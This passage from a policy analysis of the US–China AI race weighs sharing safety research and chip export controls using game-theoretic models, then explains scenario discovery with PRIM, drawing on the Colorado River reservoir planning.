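The first row begins in Preemption, where sharing clearly helps. The second begins in Trust, where sharing ends any chance of a joint pause but still lowers the overall risk if the states had more than a one in three chance of racing anyway. The third begins in Safe Harmony, where sharing makes a race possible. In Subversion, where only the trailing state races, sharing may achieve little. With a lead of 0.2 and C at 2, the risk falls only from 5.7 to 5 percent, because the leader starts racing too.

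Minimax regret favors sharing in the three cases in the table. Withholding the research could add 10 percentage points of avoidable risk in Preemption, while sharing it could add at most 5 in the other two cases. Maximin also favors sharing, because the worst risk is 5 percent with sharing and 15 percent without it. A government that accepts no more than a 1 percent risk might prefer to withhold the research, since both states could then still pause in Trust.

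A smaller safety improvement can reverse the result under minimax regret. If sharing the research cuts the risk only from 15 to 12 percent, withholding it adds 3 percentage points of risk in Preemption. But in Trust with C at 2, sharing it would turn a possible joint pause into a race with a 12 percent risk. Governments therefore have a stronger case for sharing a major safety advance than a minor one, unless they are sure the race will continue either way.

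Not all safety research makes racing safer, however. Some of it helps people recognize danger without helping anyone build a stronger system, and its value depends much less on the kind of race:

| Research | Share in nearly every world? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions and reporting formats | Yes | They record common knowledge and add no speed |
| Ways to make safety tests more reliable | Yes | They can reveal danger without removing it |
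| General standards for protecting models from theft | Yes | Each side can keep its own defenses secret |
| Warnings about specific vulnerabilities | Usually, through confidential channels | Defenders need them, but they hint at progress |
| Methods that make models more reliable | Depends | They help most in a race that will continue anyway |
| Tools for controlling very powerful AI | Depends | They may make faster development seem safe |
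| Tests of weapons or hacking ability | Depends | They can expose secrets or guide a rival's work |
| Shared computing clusters | Depends | A rival could use them to build stronger AI |

Rivals could share more of the research marked "depends" if they also agreed not to use all the added safety to move faster. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits on superintelligence would loosen as safety techniques improve, which could build risk compensation into the rules. A safer version would let capabilities rise by less than the new methods seem to justify, so that each safety advance also reduced the risk.

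## When do chip export controls help, and when do they backfire?

Chip export controls are the only one of the five policies meant to slow a rival down. Supporters expect that slowing China will give the United States time to make AI safe. Critics expect that China will become more hostile and make its own chips, and that American companies will use their lead to go faster.

### The rules in December 2026

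The United States first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. The debate now covers finished chips, the machines that make them, and access to chips through cloud services. IFP lists four ways in which Chinese organizations still get powerful chips:

- They can buy chips that the US government has approved for sale, including Nvidia's H200.
- They can smuggle in restricted chips.
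- They may be ordering chips from manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung through front companies in third countries, because Washington is choosing not to enforce its rules against this.
- They can legally rent the most advanced chips from cloud services abroad.

Washington still allows H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling the chip there, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China last quarter. Congress is trying to close the other gaps with three bills, which its leaders agreed to add to the annual defense act:

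| Bill | Target | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Chips and cloud access | No sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months; limits on remote use; 30 days for Congress to block other licenses |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines | Limits on selling and servicing equipment; 150 days for allies to adopt matching rules |

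House Republicans released the text of the defense act on December 8. RIA Novosti reports that it would make the Commerce Department refuse all licenses to sell the most advanced chips to companies based in China. It would also cap sales of certain chips to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. That is a loose limit, but if it covers only older models, it will tighten as American buyers move to newer ones.

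The MATCH Act is less certain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego considers the bill too broad and thinks it may have to wait until 2027. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon, earns about a fifth of its revenue in China. The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government calls the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). American equipment controls depend on countries that bear much of the cost and have little say in the policy.

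Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China, but CNAS estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand for 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a Senate hearing on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. The company now plans to require smaller cloud providers outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits.

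### How large the lead is

IFP estimates that controls on chipmaking equipment give the United States a 50- to 100-fold lead over China in producing AI computing power. The American lead in access is only about tenfold because of the four gaps. If American organizations had 100 units of compute, Chinese factories would supply 1 or 2 units and Chinese organizations would have about 10. On these figures, 80 to 90 percent of China's AI compute comes from American or allied technology. This estimate is rough because production and access aren't the same thing, but it indicates how much Washington could still cut off.

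Estimates of China's AI chip output vary. In June 2025 the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Even the higher figures are small compared with the 20 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, especially since each Huawei chip is less powerful than Nvidia's best. But China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and it has the electricity to do so. According to IFP, China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year.

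IFP puts the resulting lead in AI models at about eight months, while the Western experts cited earlier put it at around six. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100-fold, which would add several months. Stopping "adversarial distillation," in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, might add about another seven. That estimate comes from US industry, which has an interest in stricter rules against copying. In the best case, IFP expects a lead of more than two years.

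The total is similar if we assume that each tenfold increase in the compute gap adds eight months to the lead. A hundredfold gap would then mean a lead of 16 months, and stopping distillation would bring it to 23. If each tenfold increase added six months instead, the total would be 19. But this calculation is based on only one observation and assumes that today's entire lead comes from compute.

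### From fewer chips to more safety

The argument for export controls has four steps, each of which can fail separately: controls limit China's compute, less compute keeps its models behind, the lag gives the United States time, and Americans use that time to make AI safer.

Smuggling, front companies and cloud rentals weaken chip export controls. A ban on chip sales affects the next purchase, while a ban on new chipmaking machines mostly affects factories that would have opened years later. If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some laboratory heads expect, equipment controls such as those in the MATCH Act may do little before then. If it arrives in the 2030s, they could matter more than chip controls. IFP considers deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which print fine circuits by shining light through water, the most important chokepoint. The United States and its allies still have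 no countrywide restrictions on selling them to China.

Better training methods reduce how much a shortage of chips holds a developer back. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta had used about 31 million hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of roughly similar ability released five months earlier. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American export rules. This suggests that good engineering can offset a tenfold disadvantage in chip time, but American developers could copy DeepSeek's published methods and run them on more chips.

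Eight months is also a surprisingly short lag for a country with a tenth of the compute. If Chinese compute doubles every six months, as the compute behind leading models does, it grows about 2.5-fold in eight months. Better methods, copying, or concentrating chips on a few projects would have to make up the remaining fourfold difference. Stealing a finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could eliminate the lag almost at once, and IFP warns that American companies can't yet reliably stop a well-resourced state from doing so.

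As for the third link, a lead gives a developer only a limited amount of time. A developer that is eight months ahead can stop for eight months, or work at half speed for 16. Either way, it ends up level with its rival and eight months behind where it would have been. A rival that depends on distillation would slow down as it caught up, because it would have less to copy, so the lead might last somewhat longer.

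The last link depends on what governments and companies do. Part of the benefit comes even if American developers never slow down, because defenders get time to prepare before dangerous abilities spread. In its report, IFP expected Chinese organizations to have wide access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. That left about four months to repair software that such a model could attack. IFP also estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, so defenders would need to keep repeating this work.

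### A wider lead in the model of Roussel and colleagues

Roussel and colleagues' formulas show how a wider lead changes each state's choice. The table assumes a winner-takes-all race with technological uncertainty of 0.1. C is the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win, and the percentages are the chances of disaster.

| Leader's advantage | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
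| 0 | Both race, 15% | Both pause, 0%, or both race, 15% | Both pause, 0%, or both race, 15% |
| 0.1 | Both race, 15% | Both race, 15% | Both pause, 0%, or both race, 15% |
| 0.2 | Both race, 15% | Only the laggard races, 5.7% | Both pause, 0% |
| 0.3 | Only the laggard races, 2.7% | Only the laggard races, 2.7% | Both pause, 0% |
| 0.4 | Only the laggard races, 1.1% | Only the laggard races, 1.1% | Only the laggard races, 1.1% |

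A large lead lets the leader pause because it will probably win anyway. The laggard is more willing to race, because a joint pause would leave it almost certain to lose. But as the lead grows, the laggard's chance of winning falls, and so does the danger from its haste.

Export controls that give one state only a small lead can be worse than no controls. When C is 2, two equal states could agree to pause. But if one has an advantage of between about 0.03 and 0.17, the laggard no longer accepts a joint pause and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause alone. The leader pauses alone only if its advantage is above 0.17, which is slightly more than the 0.15 a rival can gain by cutting corners.

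Nobody knows how to convert an eight-month lead, or a tenfold gap in compute, into a number on this scale. Tighter controls make the race safer if the American lead is already large. If the lead is small, they could prevent an agreement without making Washington confident enough to slow down. Controls that Congress announces, delays and partly enforces seem more likely to produce a moderate lead than a decisive one.

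### When a leader has more to lose by waiting

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a wider lead can make the leading firm less willing to slow down. If it slows down, its profits suffer while its rival catches up, and a wider gap means a longer wait before the rival catches up and starts cooperating.

Suppose the leader is level with the safety threshold, and its rival will slow down too once it has caught up. With the earlier profit rates, safety speed and discount rate (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3) and a constant hazard above the threshold, their formulas imply these limits:

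| Hazard | Largest lead at which the leader slows down |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

The lead is the time a firm would need to cover the gap at full speed, in the same units as the earlier deployment lags. At a hazard of 0.75, a firm with a lead of 0.1 slows down, while one with a lead of 0.2 keeps racing.

This model gives both firms the same top speed, whereas export controls would lower the rival's. The formulas can be extended to a rival so slow that it never catches up, even if the leader moves only as fast as safety research. The leader then slows down only if the hazard is above 1. Below that, it has no future cooperation to wait for, and it gains more from going faster than from being safer. Controls that slow a rival this much can therefore let the leader set the pace of AI without giving it a reason to choose a safe one.

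The two models give different results mainly because a leader that pauses keeps its head start in the first and gradually loses it in the second. The second model is also of firms that care only about profit. A government might slow down at a lower level of hazard than such firms would, but it would have to make its companies slow down too.

### Export controls in the four strategic worlds

Chip export controls help in Subversion, where only the trailing state races. Raising the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the risk of disaster from 5.7 to 2.7 percent. The leader is already being careful, so the remaining danger comes from the state that the controls slow down.

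In Preemption, controls reduce the chance of disaster only if they are strong enough. When C is 1, both states keep racing and the chance of disaster stays at 15 percent until the advantage passes about 0.22. Weaker controls still make the leader more likely to win, which matters to an official who fears Chinese dominance more than an accident.

Controls are most likely to backfire in the Trust world. A trailing state that would have paused may take them as proof that the leader intends to win. Even if it believes the leader's assurances, it may reject a pause that locks in its defeat. Exempting chips for medicine or ordinary business might ease the suspicion but wouldn't remove the objection to such a pause. Sharing the benefits of a safe victory could remove that objection.

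Controls bring little benefit in Safe Harmony because both states already pause. They may do slight harm if C is close to 4, because a very large lead then gives the laggard a reason to race. If C is above about 4.2, no lead is large enough to have this effect.

### Retaliation and self-sufficiency

China can also impose its own controls. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. That October it announced much broader limits that would have covered some goods made outside China. Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce in which China suspended the October limits for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending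 export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

That truce is good evidence that China can make export controls too damaging for Washington to keep expanding. It is weaker evidence that controls destroy trust, because the two governments kept negotiating. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defense act, saying it threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Trump and Xi still met twice that fall and promised a crisis channel.

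Critics also argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry. When Chinese companies could buy the best American chips, they had little reason to choose worse ones from Huawei. A ban gives Huawei guaranteed customers, whose money and feedback help it improve. But Beijing set up its first large national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls, and in 2025 Chinese regulators told large companies to stop buying some of the chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them. Controls have probably sped up a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

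This dispute matters more for chips than for chipmaking machines. China stays dependent if it can buy chips but not the machines to make them. Banning chips while selling the machines gives China both a reason to replace the chips and the means to do so. If Congress passes the AI OVERWATCH Act and drops the MATCH Act, it will move toward that second policy, although existing limits on the most advanced machines would remain.

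### Bargaining power and the risk of attack

IFP argues that a longer lead would strengthen the United States in negotiations over global AI risks. For example, China might accept inspections or limits on training in return for chips. If 80 to 90 percent of its compute does depend on foreign technology, the offer would be valuable.

But a threat to cut off supplies loses its force once the supplier has carried it out, and an offer to restore them loses value as Chinese production grows. A ban written into law for at least 18 months would also stop a president from offering Blackwell chips in a deal during that time. Congress could allow such an offer by letting the president lift the ban in exchange for a verified agreement. That would invite lobbying from Nvidia, but without such a clause the ban would be little use in negotiations.

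A desperate rival might also look for other ways to avoid losing. In the example where C is 2, once the leader is pausing, the laggard's expected payoff falls from 0.21 when it is behind by 0.2 to 0.10 at 0.3 and 0.04 at 0.4. Suppose sabotaging the leader's data centers were worth 0.15 to the laggard, after allowing for retaliation. It would then hold back at a gap of 0.2 but attack at 0.3 or 0.4. Roussel and colleagues' model doesn't include sabotage, so the falling risk of disaster in its results leaves out a danger that may be rising.

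Taiwan adds to this concern because TSMC makes most of the chips there. The less China can buy from TSMC, the less it would lose if a war destroyed its factories. This is a reason for caution about a total cutoff, though many other things would affect a decision to go to war.

### Whether anyone spends the lead on safety

IFP suggests that a longer lead over China would let American companies move computing power from automated AI research into safety work and useful products. These companies compete mainly with each other, though, so an eight-month American lead gives OpenAI no spare time if Anthropic or Google is only weeks behind. A law that slowed all of them together could solve this problem, but the three bills, as Faisal describes them, don't require developers to use the lead for safety.

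Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which shows how much delay such a law might cause. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and China kept going, an eight-month lead would cover two to four waits, and a two-year lead would cover eight to twelve. This is the best argument for linking export controls to pacing, because a government that wants to slow its own companies needs to know how long it can do so without losing its lead.

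So far there is little sign of such restraint. Since early 2026, when American companies were already ahead, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster than before. IFP notes that the US government restricted the deployment of Claude Mythos, which shows some willingness to give up speed, although keeping a finished model from customers is different from delaying the next one.

Controls may even speed up the leader. IFP points out that chips are scarce, so every chip sold to China is one that American organizations can't use. A ban therefore leaves more chips for American laboratories. If they use them to train stronger models, capabilities will move further ahead of safety research. IFP reports that leading companies already use more of their compute to develop new models than to serve customers, so this outcome is quite likely unless their incentives change.

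### What would show who is right

Several developments over the next year or two could help settle the argument:

| What to watch | Would support controls | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag in AI models | Grows by several months as the gaps close | Stays at six to eight months |
| Chinese chip production | Remains a few percent of American and allied output | Grows much faster after sales stop |
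| American developers | Delay risky work or move compute to safety | Use the extra chips to go faster |
| Talks with China | Beijing offers limits or inspections in return for chips | Beijing leaves the talks or adds new mineral limits |
| Theft and sabotage | No increase as the lead grows | More attempts against American laboratories |

The first two rows test whether controls slow China's AI progress, and the third tests whether slowing it makes anyone safer. A longer Chinese lag could also come from better protection against distillation. To separate the two causes, analysts could compare Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad with those that rely on Huawei chips. If both groups fall behind equally, chips are probably not the main cause.

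IFP's forecast about Claude Mythos is an early test of the US lead. If no Chinese organization can widely use a comparable model by early 2027, the lead is longer than IFP assumed, even before the new bills take effect.

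## How can analysts find the conditions under which a policy fails?

Export controls can make one kind of race safer and another more dangerous, depending on the lead, how much harm a disaster would do and how the rival reacts. An analyst can find the dangerous combinations by hand when there are three or four conditions like these, but needs a computer to search twenty conditions across thousands of simulated futures. This kind of search is called scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes its scenarios as sets of future states of the world in which a proposed policy misses its goals. For example, the Southern California water plan failed under a combination of low rainfall, poor seepage and scarcer imports. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant,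 2009) explains that the purpose is to help people hedge against the conditions that would make a policy fail.

### From thousands of runs to a few limits

The search has three steps:

1. Analysts choose the uncertain inputs and a range for each one, then run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations.
2. They set a standard and mark every run in which the policy misses it.
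3. An algorithm looks for a few limits on the inputs that enclose most of the failures and not many successes.

Analysts call such a set of limits a box, because limits on two inputs form a rectangle on a chart.

The usual search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher developed. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) sets out how it works:

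1. Start with a box that holds every run.
2. For each input, consider cutting off the runs with the lowest values or those with the highest. Four inputs give eight possible cuts.
3. Make the cut that leaves the largest share of failures among the remaining runs.
4. Repeat until the box reaches a minimum size.
5. Try adding thin slices back, and keep any that raise the share of failures.

PRIM is called "patient" because each cut is small. Getting from 1,000 runs to 50 takes about 28 cuts if each removes 10 percent of the remaining runs, and about 58 if each removes 5 percent. Smaller cuts make PRIM less likely to discard a large group of failures early on, and they give the analyst more boxes to choose from.

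PRIM always makes the best immediate cut, so it can miss a better box that requires a worse cut first. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016) warns about this weakness, which PRIM shares with other methods that improve a result one step at a time.

### Coverage and density

*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) gives three measures of a good box. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of runs inside the box that fail. Interpretability depends on how many inputs the box limits, since people can remember two or three conditions but not nine.

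Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and PRIM finds a box with 180 runs, of which 150 fail. Coverage is 150 / 200, or 75 percent, and density is 150 / 180, or 83 percent. Outside the box, only 50 of 820 runs fail, or 6 percent. The conditions that define the box therefore separate failures from successes well, although they miss a quarter of the failures.

Shrinking a box usually raises its density and lowers its coverage. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows this with data from Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert's 2010 paper on scenario discovery. The data come from an energy policy study in which 89 of 882 runs were failures. The last row of the table shows CART, an alternative method that repeatedly splits the runs into smaller groups.

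| Result | Inputs limited | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest PRIM box | 6 | 51% | 100% |
| PRIM box the analyst chose | 4 | 75% | 77% |
| The chosen box without its weakest limit | 3 | 76% | 72% |
| CART's two best boxes together | 2 | 83% | 57% |

The policy tends to fail in the three-input box, where biomass is scarce, the fallback source of biomass is expensive and energy demand barely responds to prices. The other 21 failures are scattered, and PRIM found no useful second box for them.

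According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often achieves higher coverage and density than PRIM but tends to produce too many boxes to be readable. Studies have therefore generally found PRIM more useful for policy. The choice is less clear in this example, because CART's two boxes contain more of the failures but also many more successes.

### Drought limits on the Colorado River

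The US Bureau of Reclamation recently used PRIM to compare rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the two largest reservoirs on the Colorado River. The existing rules expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), part of a draft environmental study, describes the design. Analysts combined 400 sequences of future river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs to create 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060. They simulated every proposed set of rules in each future.

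One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, which is 10 feet above the lowest level at which its dam can generate electricity. The analysts tested how well 15 statistics of river flow, such as the driest single year and the wettest decade, predicted whether a proposal would meet the goal. PRIM can limit several inputs at once, but they applied it to one statistic at a time to keep the results easy to understand. For each statistic, they looked for a cutoff at which about 90 percent of the futures on the safe side met the goal. They then picked the statistic that best predicted failure.

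Analysts found that under a proposal called Supply Driven, the lake is likely to drop below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during a ten-year drought. (An acre-foot would cover an acre one foot deep.) The flow averaged 11.8 million in the worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, so the proposal would probably fail if that drought happened again.

This result mostly doesn't depend on any one set of flow forecasts being right, which is why the Bureau values it. But the 90 percent rule does depend on the mix of futures in the sample. Adding very wet futures, in which almost any proposal succeeds, would lower the cutoff. The cutoff of 11.9 is less than 1 percent above the 11.8 of the worst drought on record, so a slightly different sample might have put it below that drought's level.

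Planners used the same kind of analysis to design new proposals. The Bureau put a tool online that let people write their own operating rules, test them in thousands of futures and see where they failed. By November 2025, its 791 registered users had created 356 strategies. The Bureau says the tool played a major role in shaping one of the draft's proposals and helped federal agencies agree on the performance goals behind another.

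It is less clear how much the analysis influenced the final choice. The final study used the same number of flow sequences, according to a RiverWare conference abstract (2026). But the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* reports that the parties never reached consensus on long-term rules. In August 2026 the government adopted a ten-year framework with detailed rules for only the first two years (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). Scenario discovery can show the conditions under which each proposal fails, but the parties still have to agree on who will use less water.

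### Where an offer of a joint pause would fail

Roussel and colleagues' model illustrates what a similar search might look for in an AI race. Suppose the policy is to offer a joint pause, and it fails when a race is the only stable outcome, a world they call Preemption. The four uncertain inputs are the leader's advantage, the winner's advantage (W), the cost of a disaster (C) and technological uncertainty (σ).

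Roussel and colleagues map the four worlds for three combinations of W and σ. In every map, Preemption lies where the cost of a disaster is low and the lead is small. Its region is largest when the winner takes all and even a modest lead usually decides the race, and it shrinks when the loser still gets something or when luck matters more.

This model is simple enough that analysts don't need PRIM, because its formulas give the exact edge of the region. A race is the only stable outcome when two things are true: the laggard would rather race than accept a joint pause, and the leader would rather race than pause alone. A growing lead makes the laggard keener to race but the leader less so. For the three maps, the formulas give:

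| Setting | Equal states can only race if C is below | Highest C at which states can only race | Lead at that point | Lead beyond which this never happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The race that is hardest to stop is therefore between a leader and a close follower, not between exact equals. On a chart of the lead against C, the region looks like a lopsided tent, so a rectangular box can't fit it exactly. The table below compares two boxes for W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The percentages are areas calculated from the formulas, not from a simulation, and they count every point on the chart equally.

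| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Lead up to 0.19 and C up to 1.5 | 55% | 100% |
| Lead up to 0.22 and C up to 2.5 | 89% | 84% |

The larger box is probably more useful as a warning, since it misses only about a tenth of the region. *REDS* (2019) mentions a version of PRIM that produces slanted boxes, which could fit even better. But officials would find a rule that combines the lead with the cost of a disaster harder to use.

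Knowing the conditions under which a policy fails also suggests how to repair it. Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.13 and C is 2.5. In a winner-takes-all race, both states race and the offer fails. If the leader could credibly promise the laggard 30 percent of the value of a safe victory, W would fall to 0.7 and both states would pause. An analyst could then add "joint pause with shared benefits" to the list of policies and search for the conditions under which it fails.

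### What the answer depends on

Changing the definition of failure can reverse the advice. Suppose the offer fails whenever the laggard would reject a joint pause, even if the leader would pause alone, so that subversion, where only the laggard races, also counts as failure. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the offer then fails when C is below 1.6 for equal states, and this limit rises to about 4.2 when the lead is very large. A large lead therefore makes failure more likely, whereas it prevents failure under the original definition. Both definitions are valid, but a government that wants a treaty needs the stricter one.

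The ranges analysts choose also matter. If they vary the lead evenly from 0 to 0.5 and C from 0 to 5, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a race is the only stable outcome in about 21 percent of the combinations. If they vary C from 0 to 50 instead, the share falls to 2 percent, although the race itself hasn't changed. The two boxes would keep the same coverage and density, but 1,000 runs would contain only about 20 failures for PRIM to learn from. For such problems, *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* recommends active learning, which means choosing each new run where more data would help most.

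Analysts often vary each input independently, which can mislead when the inputs are connected. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities* warns that assumptions about the inputs' ranges and independence can affect which factors look most important and which policies look most robust. In an AI race, for example, governments' estimates of the prize and the danger may rise together. Varying the two separately would produce many combinations that few governments would believe.

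A search can't find a failure that depends on something the model leaves out. The four inputs don't include inspections, for example, so PRIM could never show that a pause fails when inspectors take too long to notice cheating. Roussel and colleagues list other omissions. Their model has only two states, and they expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause, so a box with 100 percent density in this model could still be a poor guide to a race with five competitors. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although an American president has to think about the next election as well. And it ends when one state builds superintelligence, while in a real race the loser might keep going and cause a disaster later.

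### Why a frequent failure may be unlikely

Analysts usually choose the futures they test to cover many different conditions, not to match how likely those conditions are. A policy that fails in 20 percent of those futures therefore doesn't necessarily have a one in five chance of failing.

The Colorado River sample is a good test of the reservoirs, but the share of its futures in which a lake runs low is not a forecast of how likely that is. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that an algorithm chose half of the 400 flow sequences to differ as much as possible from those already in the sample. Before part of that selection, the analysts removed 996 of 5,600 candidates for being implausibly wet. In at least half of the final sequences, the worst droughts lasting from 2 to 20 years are more severe than any on record.

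Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reports that some experts still found the draft too optimistic, because they thought its flow estimates didn't allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring. This objection is stronger against failure percentages than against the drought cutoff, because someone who expects a drier river can accept the cutoff of 11.9 million acre-feet and conclude that the river is more likely to fall below it.

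The same approach can help officials who disagree about an AI race. In the earlier example with 1,000 runs, the policy fails 83 percent of the time inside the box and 6 percent of the time outside it. If those rates hold, an official who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of being inside the box should expect the policy to fail 14 percent of the time, and one who thinks the chance is 60 percent should expect it to fail 52 percent of the time. They can then debate whether the dangerous conditions are present rather than the policy as a whole.

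That argument would be harder to settle for AI than for a river. The Bureau could compare its cutoff with more than a century of flow records, but nobody has a similar record of how much governments fear losing control of AI. A government that wanted to look determined to race would also have a reason to hide that fear.
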